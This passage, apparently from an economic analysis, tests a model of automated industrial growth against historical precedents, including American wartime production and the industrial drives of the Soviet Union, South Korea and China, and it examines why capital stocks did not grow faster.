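The wartime growth rates look similar to or faster than Binder's maximum rates, but they apply to products that began as a tiny part of the economy. Tank makers could double their output by taking steel and workers from carmakers, but steelmakers had no comparable industry to take from, and steel output only doubled over the whole mobilisation. American and European shell output grew more slowly than American tank output had, although shells are much simpler to make. This suggests that demand has less effect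 when a government does not reorganise the rest of its economy.

### Learning and disruption

Ilzetzki and the economic historian Alexander Field reach apparently opposite conclusions about whether the rapid wartime change made factories more or less efficient. The answer would matter for an automated transition.

Ilzetzki studied 61 aircraft plants. The government tended to give large orders to plants that were already efficient, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the benefit of large orders. Instead, he measured demand for a plant's bombers by how many bombers all the other plants were making, which depended largely on military strategy and little on the efficiency of any single plant. For each extra 1% of demand, productivity rose by about a third of a percent within a year. Plants that were already using their equipment intensively gained about twice as much as the rest, because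 they could not simply add hours and instead improved production lines, sent more work to subcontractors and reduced absenteeism.

In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) finds that total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) in manufacturing as a whole rose by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944. Firms had to make unfamiliar products, hoarded materials and stopped production when parts ran out.

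Both results can be right. Field gives the example of a factory switching from the B-24 bomber to the larger B-29. The cost of each model falls as workers gain experience, but costs jump at the changeover, so overall productivity can fall even while workers steadily improve at making every product. Ilzetzki compares plants with each other in the same month, which removes any disruption that affects them all equally. Learning may also explain only part of the wartime fall in costs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, attribute about half of the fall to experience and the other half to a general trend over time.

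An automated transition would probably suffer the productivity losses Field describes at the start, when thousands of factories changed products at once. A fall of 3.7% a year for three years makes factories about a tenth less productive. In the small machinery and power economy, this would reduce the growth rate from 0.625 to about 0.54. The benefits of learning would last longer than they did in the war, because an economy that had learned to make machine tools cheaply would go on making them. Most wartime experience lost its value in 1945, when the country stopped making the weapons.

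### Whether it was a production miracle

The Institute for National Strategic Studies argues that wartime production grew through the conversion of existing industry and a great deal of public money, not through a miracle. It notes that industrial production rose by 45% between 1941 and 1944, not much more than the 38% rise between 1921 and 1924. The comparison understates the wartime achievement, because 1921 was a deep recession year, while output in 1941 was already well above its pre-war level. But the Institute is right that the enormous increase in weapons is a poor measure of how much the economy grew.

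Rockoff agrees with Field that there was no miracle, and concludes that a country that did this through work and spending could make a similar effort again, this time to switch to renewable energy. Hacker (2025), in *Arsenal of Democracy*, is more cautious. Pre-war planners expected mobilisation to take 18 months, but it took several years, even though the United States had the world's largest reserve of industry to convert. Hacker thinks a repeat would probably take longer today, because American manufacturing has shrunk and depends on complex global supply chains. On this view, China's economy today is more like the American economy of 1940 than the present American economy is.

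### Weapons, workers and automated growth

The mobilisation took about three and a half years, from the fall of France in mid-1940 to the peak in November 1943. This is close to Binder's four years for a first doubling of electricity. But weapons cannot produce more weapons, so their output could grow only as long as the government supplied more steel, workers and factory space. An automated economy that put the same effort into producing machines would have more capacity each year to continue. On Field's figures, government-owned plants added 8% to the country's manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50% in 1944. If private capital stayed level, the total grew by about 11% a year, far below the rates in Binder's model. When the weapons orders stopped, real GDP fell by 20.6% in 1946, according to the Independent Institute.

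Labour was the other limit. By 1943 only 1.9% of the civilian labour force was unemployed, and the shortage became severe towards the end of the war. Aircraft plants never came close to running around the clock. Ilzetzki estimates that the median plant used 52% of its possible staffed hours at the end of 1942, or about 87 hours a week, compared with 60 before the war. For emergency utilisation, Binder assumes almost twice as many hours as the 1942 figure. People would have to work the extra shifts until there were enough robots, and the aircraft industry did not staff such shifts even in wartime.

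## Industrialisation in the Soviet Union, South Korea and China

The Soviet Union, South Korea and China built steel mills, machine works and power stations, so their growth is a closer precedent for an automated economy than that of wartime America, which made weapons. All three could also draw workers from farms, so they can be used to test whether a shortage of labour has kept economies from growing faster.

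The Soviet output figures below come from *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012). The data on the growth of Korea's capital stock come from FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for Republic of Korea*, which republishes data from the Penn World Table, a database for comparing national accounts. The other figures are round numbers from national statistics and older Western estimates.

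| | Soviet Union, 1928–1940 | South Korea, 1973–1979 | China, 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment as a share of GDP | an eighth, rising to a quarter | a quarter, rising to over a third | a third, rising to over 45% |
| Yearly growth of the capital stock | about 9% | 12.5% | 10% or somewhat more |
| Doubling time of iron or steel output (years) | 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Doubling time of electricity output (years) | 3.8 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
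| Doubling time of machine-tool output (years) | 2.8 | – | about 5 |
| Source of machines | Germany and the United States, later its own factories | mainly Japan and the United States | its own factories, with imports from Japan and Germany |
| Source of workers | farms | farms | farms |

The table has near precedents for Binder's first doubling of electricity, which takes four years, but none for his second, which takes two. The precedents also started from very little electricity. The Soviet Union generated about 5 terawatt-hours in 1928, less than one large nuclear reactor now produces in a year.

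### The Soviet Union

Stalin's five-year plans prioritised investment in machinery, metals and power, much as Feldman had recommended. Between 1928 and 1940, output of pig iron rose 4.5-fold, electricity ninefold and machine tools 20-fold, while GDP per person rose by 80%.

At first, much of the equipment came from abroad. American firms drew up the first plans for the steelworks at Magnitogorsk and designed the tractor plant at Stalingrad. The government paid for imports partly by exporting grain, about 5 million tonnes a year in 1930 and 1931. By the late 1930s, Soviet factories made most of the country's machines.

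Cheremukhin and colleagues estimate that agriculture's share of the labour force fell from 74% to 54% over the period. *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2022) uses a later estimate by the same group, in which farming had 87% of workers in 1928 but produced only 48% of GDP. On those figures, the average worker outside farming produced about seven times as much as the average farm worker, and moving 20% of all workers off the farms would raise GDP by 69%. If farming had 74% of workers, the gain would be only 27%. Both results assume that each newcomer gets as much equipment as the workers already in industry. The gain therefore depended on how fast the country could build or buy machines.

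The state obtained the savings by force. It drove peasants onto collective farms, where it could take their grain at low prices, and deported about 2.5 million people whom it classed as kulaks, or richer peasants. Between 5 million and 10.8 million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Ukraine had the most deaths, and Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population. From 1940, new laws punished workers for absence and for changing jobs without permission, and courts imposed fines or correctional labour on about 13 million people under these and wartime decrees.

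Historians disagree about how far living standards fell. Early Western studies found that consumption per person did not return to its 1928 level until the late 1940s or early 1950s. Robert Allen's *Farm to Factory* (2003) gives a more optimistic account, but critics dispute how he estimated how much food was left for people to eat. Household surveys show that people ate somewhat fewer calories in the 1930s than in the 1920s, but mortality fell outside the famine years.

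### What Stalin's policy achieved

Allen argues that the plans sped up growth. He simulated the Soviet economy with a version of Feldman's model, and credits its growth to investment in heavy industry and the movement of underemployed peasants into factories. Cheremukhin and colleagues agree that moving labour and capital raised output, but they find that productivity within each sector did badly.

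Their method measures frictions, meaning anything that keeps workers and capital from moving to where they would produce most. A large wage gap between town and country, for example, suggests that something stops people from moving. Soviet wages and prices are a poor guide to scarcity, so the economists use quantities to infer the frictions that would have produced the same result in a market. They can then replace those frictions with Tsarist or Japanese ones and recalculate the economy's path.

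*The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, the published version of this work, concludes that monopoly power and barriers to new firms were the main reason Tsarist Russia failed to industrialise. Soviet planning removed much of this obstacle. But productivity was about 10% below the Tsarist trend in agriculture and 7% below it in manufacturing, so total output was roughly what the old trend would have produced. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on an earlier version, similarly judges that the end of monopoly power largely made up for the inefficiency of central planning.

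The verdict on Stalin's industrialisation depends heavily on the alternative it is compared with. One alternative is that the government kept the New Economic Policy, the partly private economy of the 1920s. If productivity under that policy had grown by 0.5% a year, as it did under the Tsars, Stalin's economy would have been behind the alternative at first but ahead by the end of the 1930s. With productivity growth of 2% a year, as in Japan at the time, Stalin's economy would have been far behind throughout. Another economist, Korolev, used the experience of other countries to project how Russia would have developed without the 1917 revolution. Most of his estimates put Russia below the actual Soviet level in the 1930s, though they vary with the method.

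Zhuravskaya and colleagues side with Cheremukhin's group, though the two groups share an author, Sergei Guriev. They report that both sides of the debate agree the Soviet Union would probably have done better if it had kept the New Economic Policy and not collectivised the farms. On this evidence, collectivisation, which led to the famine, added little or no growth.

### South Korea's heavy and chemical industry drive

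South Korea began its industrial drive in January 1973 and ended it after President Park Chung-hee was assassinated in 1979. The government targeted steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) explains that the motive was military. In 1969 President Nixon had announced that the United States would no longer provide direct military support to its Asian allies, and South Korea had no arms industry. Foreign lenders doubted that the country could build one. The World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank blocked an early steel mill in 1969, with the World Bank arguing that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel".

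The government's main tool was credit. Half of all domestic lending was subsidised, at interest rates about five percentage points below normal, and after 1973 the government steered these loans towards heavy industry. Firms in the targeted industries also paid little duty on imported inputs. Korea borrowed heavily to buy machines abroad, and its foreign debt rose from about $4 billion to $20 billion during the drive. Over the 1970s, farming's share of employment fell from half to about a third.

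Lane compares the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing in each year from 1967 to 1986, using 1972 as the baseline. The two groups had grown at similar rates before the drive, which makes it more plausible that the policy caused the later gap. Relative to the others, the targeted industries more than doubled their output and raised their output per worker by more than 15%. Most of the extra output therefore came from employing more people, with the machines and materials they needed, rather than from making each worker more productive.

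The other industries kept growing, and Lane finds no sign that the drive deprived them of investment. He also compares Korean industries with the same industries abroad, in case world demand had favoured heavy industry everywhere, and finds that Korea's heavy exports still pulled ahead after 1973. These comparisons cannot show how much the drive sped up growth in the whole country, because they leave out anything that affected every Korean industry equally.

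Some results came late. The government wanted heavy industry to supply half of exports by 1980 but reached that goal only in 1983. Industries that bought the new steel and chemicals also became stronger exporters, mostly after the drive had ended.

South Korea's capital stock doubled between 1973 and 1979, growing by 17% in 1978. The forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* gives a peak of about 13.2% a year, which is too low for a single year but about right as an average for the late 1970s. Capital also grew by 14% in both 1990 and 1991, long after the industrial drive of the 1970s, so investment on this scale did not depend on one policy.

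### The Great Leap Forward

China's capital stock grew almost as fast two decades earlier, with disastrous results. In 1958 Mao Zedong set out to double steel output within a year. Peasants left the fields to build dams and melt scrap metal in backyard furnaces. Investment rose from 22% of GDP in 1957 to 29% in 1958, according to FRED's *Share of Gross Capital Formation at Current Purchasing Power Parities for China*. The capital stock grew by 12% in 1958, 16% in 1959 and 11% in 1960, according to FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for China*.

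China's GDP still fell by 7% between 1958 and 1960, and by 1961 it was a quarter below its 1958 level, according to FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for China*. Output per unit of labour and capital fell by 22% between 1958 and 1961 in FRED's *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for China*. About 3 million of the 11 million tonnes of steel that officials reported for 1958 was too poor to use. Officials also exaggerated the harvest, and the state used their figures to decide how much grain to take. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to 45 million.

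Capital stock statistics measure spending on buildings and equipment, whether or not these produce anything useful. The 16% growth in China's capital stock in 1959 therefore does not show that an economy can expand its useful capacity that fast. An automated economy would not have to take workers off farms to run furnaces, but it could still build useless plants if those reporting on progress had reason to exaggerate. Binder's model excludes this danger because its planner always knows what each industry can produce.

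Cheremukhin's group also compared Mao's policies from 1957 with Stalin's from 1928. China moved workers out of farming more slowly than the Soviet Union and damaged farm productivity more, but its manufacturing productivity grew faster. The overall effects on GDP per person were similar.

### China after 2000

China's later boom lasted much longer. Investment has exceeded 40% of GDP since about 2004, and well over 100 million people have left the countryside to work in factories and on building sites. Steel output rose from 129 million tonnes in 2000 to 639 million in 2010. China's boom is better evidence than Korea's of how fast a large industry can grow, because China was already the world's largest steelmaker in 2000, whereas Korea made barely a million tonnes a year when its drive began.

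Even so, Chinese steel output took more than four years to double, whereas primary metals output doubles within months in Binder's model. This is partly because metals are less than 1% of American output, so redirected investment would expand the industry faster than in China, where steel was a much larger share of the economy. Binder's model also assumes that new mills start producing immediately, which was not possible for Chinese steelmakers.

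Electricity output grew more slowly than steel output over the decade. According to the forum post, electricity output rose by 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007, which agrees with Chinese statistics and gives a doubling time of 5.2 years.

A few newer industries have grown at the rates that Binder calculates for a whole economy. Chinese factories made about 1.4 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles in 2020 and 12.9 million in 2024, so output doubled every 15 months. But total vehicle production rose only from 25 million to 31 million. Carmakers could move workers, suppliers and buildings from petrol cars, much as American carmakers had when they turned to tanks.

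Batteries are stronger evidence, because manufacturers needed new plants and new supplies of refined materials. Battery output rose from about 80 gigawatt-hours in 2020 to about 1,100 in 2024, though the later figure includes more batteries for power grids. Output doubled about every 13 months, with human workers and existing construction methods. But the industry was still a small part of the economy and could draw on the rest of it for steel, power and builders.

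### Why capital did not grow faster

The fastest yearly growth of a national capital stock in these cases is Korea's 17% in 1978, which equals a continuous rate of 0.16. The maximum continuous rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* are 0.53 to 0.71, or 70% to 103% a year.

Binder attributes the difference mainly to labour. This explains the three cases only in part, because each country had more people on farms than farming needed. In Feldman's two-industry economy, which never runs short of workers, the machine industry could grow at 0.67 a year. Soviet machine-tool output grew at 0.25 a year, even with imported equipment, so something other than the number of workers must have held it back.

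Consumption accounts for much of the gap. Korea invested roughly a third of its output, so if it could have grown at 0.6 a year by investing everything, it would have grown at about 0.2 by investing a third. Its capital stock grew at 0.12 a year on average and 0.16 at most. Some of the remaining difference comes from houses and roads, which add to the capital stock but produce no machines.

Korea could not have invested all of its output, because its workers had to eat. When production depends on people, it requires some consumption, and the amount rises with every worker who moves to a city and needs food and housing there. In this sense labour did limit growth, though more through what workers needed to live on than through how many there were. Robots instead need power, computing and repairs, which Binder's rates already include.

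A rich country can also save a larger share of its output. The Soviet Union was investing only about a quarter of its output when it cut consumption to the point of famine. Binder's planner can invest far more without cutting consumption, because the extra investment comes from growth in output.

Skilled workers were scarcer than workers in general. The Stalingrad tractor plant was supposed to make 2,000 tractors in the summer of 1930 but made 43, because few of its workers had ever used such machines. The forum post argues that skill also limits the supply of equipment. An MRI scanner can cost more than $1 million, largely because specialists make its magnet in small numbers, using equipment that is itself hard to make. If AI supplied that skill cheaply, complex machines could become much cheaper. The author took the cost breakdown from an AI model and does not trust its exact figures. The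 argument is also weaker for steel and cement, whose producers spend heavily on fuel and large plants. But it supports a broader version of Binder's explanation, in which the workers in short supply are engineers and machinists.

Waste can explain only part of the gap. To reduce growth from 0.6 to 0.16 by itself, it would have to make nearly three quarters of new machines useless. Imports raised growth, because the Soviet Union and Korea could buy machines they could not yet make. They could do this only while they had grain to sell or lenders to borrow from, but they still had an easier start than an automated world economy would.

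Institutions mattered most before the booms began. Monopolies held back Tsarist industry for decades, and foreign lenders delayed Korea's first large steel mill. Capable robots would not remove such obstacles, but the prospect of very high returns would give governments and investors more reason to remove them.

A shortage of workers is easier to see later, when the farms had fewer people to spare. Young finds in *The Tyranny of Numbers* that East Asia's fast-growing economies had doubled, tripled or quadrupled the share of GDP they invested, while their productivity grew at ordinary rates. In 1994 Krugman compared this growth to the Soviet Union's and expected it to slow in the same way. Soviet growth in GDP per person had slowed from 3.4% a year in the 1950s to 0.7% in the 1980s. Korea's capital stock grew by 17% in 1978 but by only 3% in 2023. A limited workforce would produce this pattern,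 but both countries also had fewer foreign techniques left to copy, so these figures cannot show how much of the slowdown was due to labour alone.
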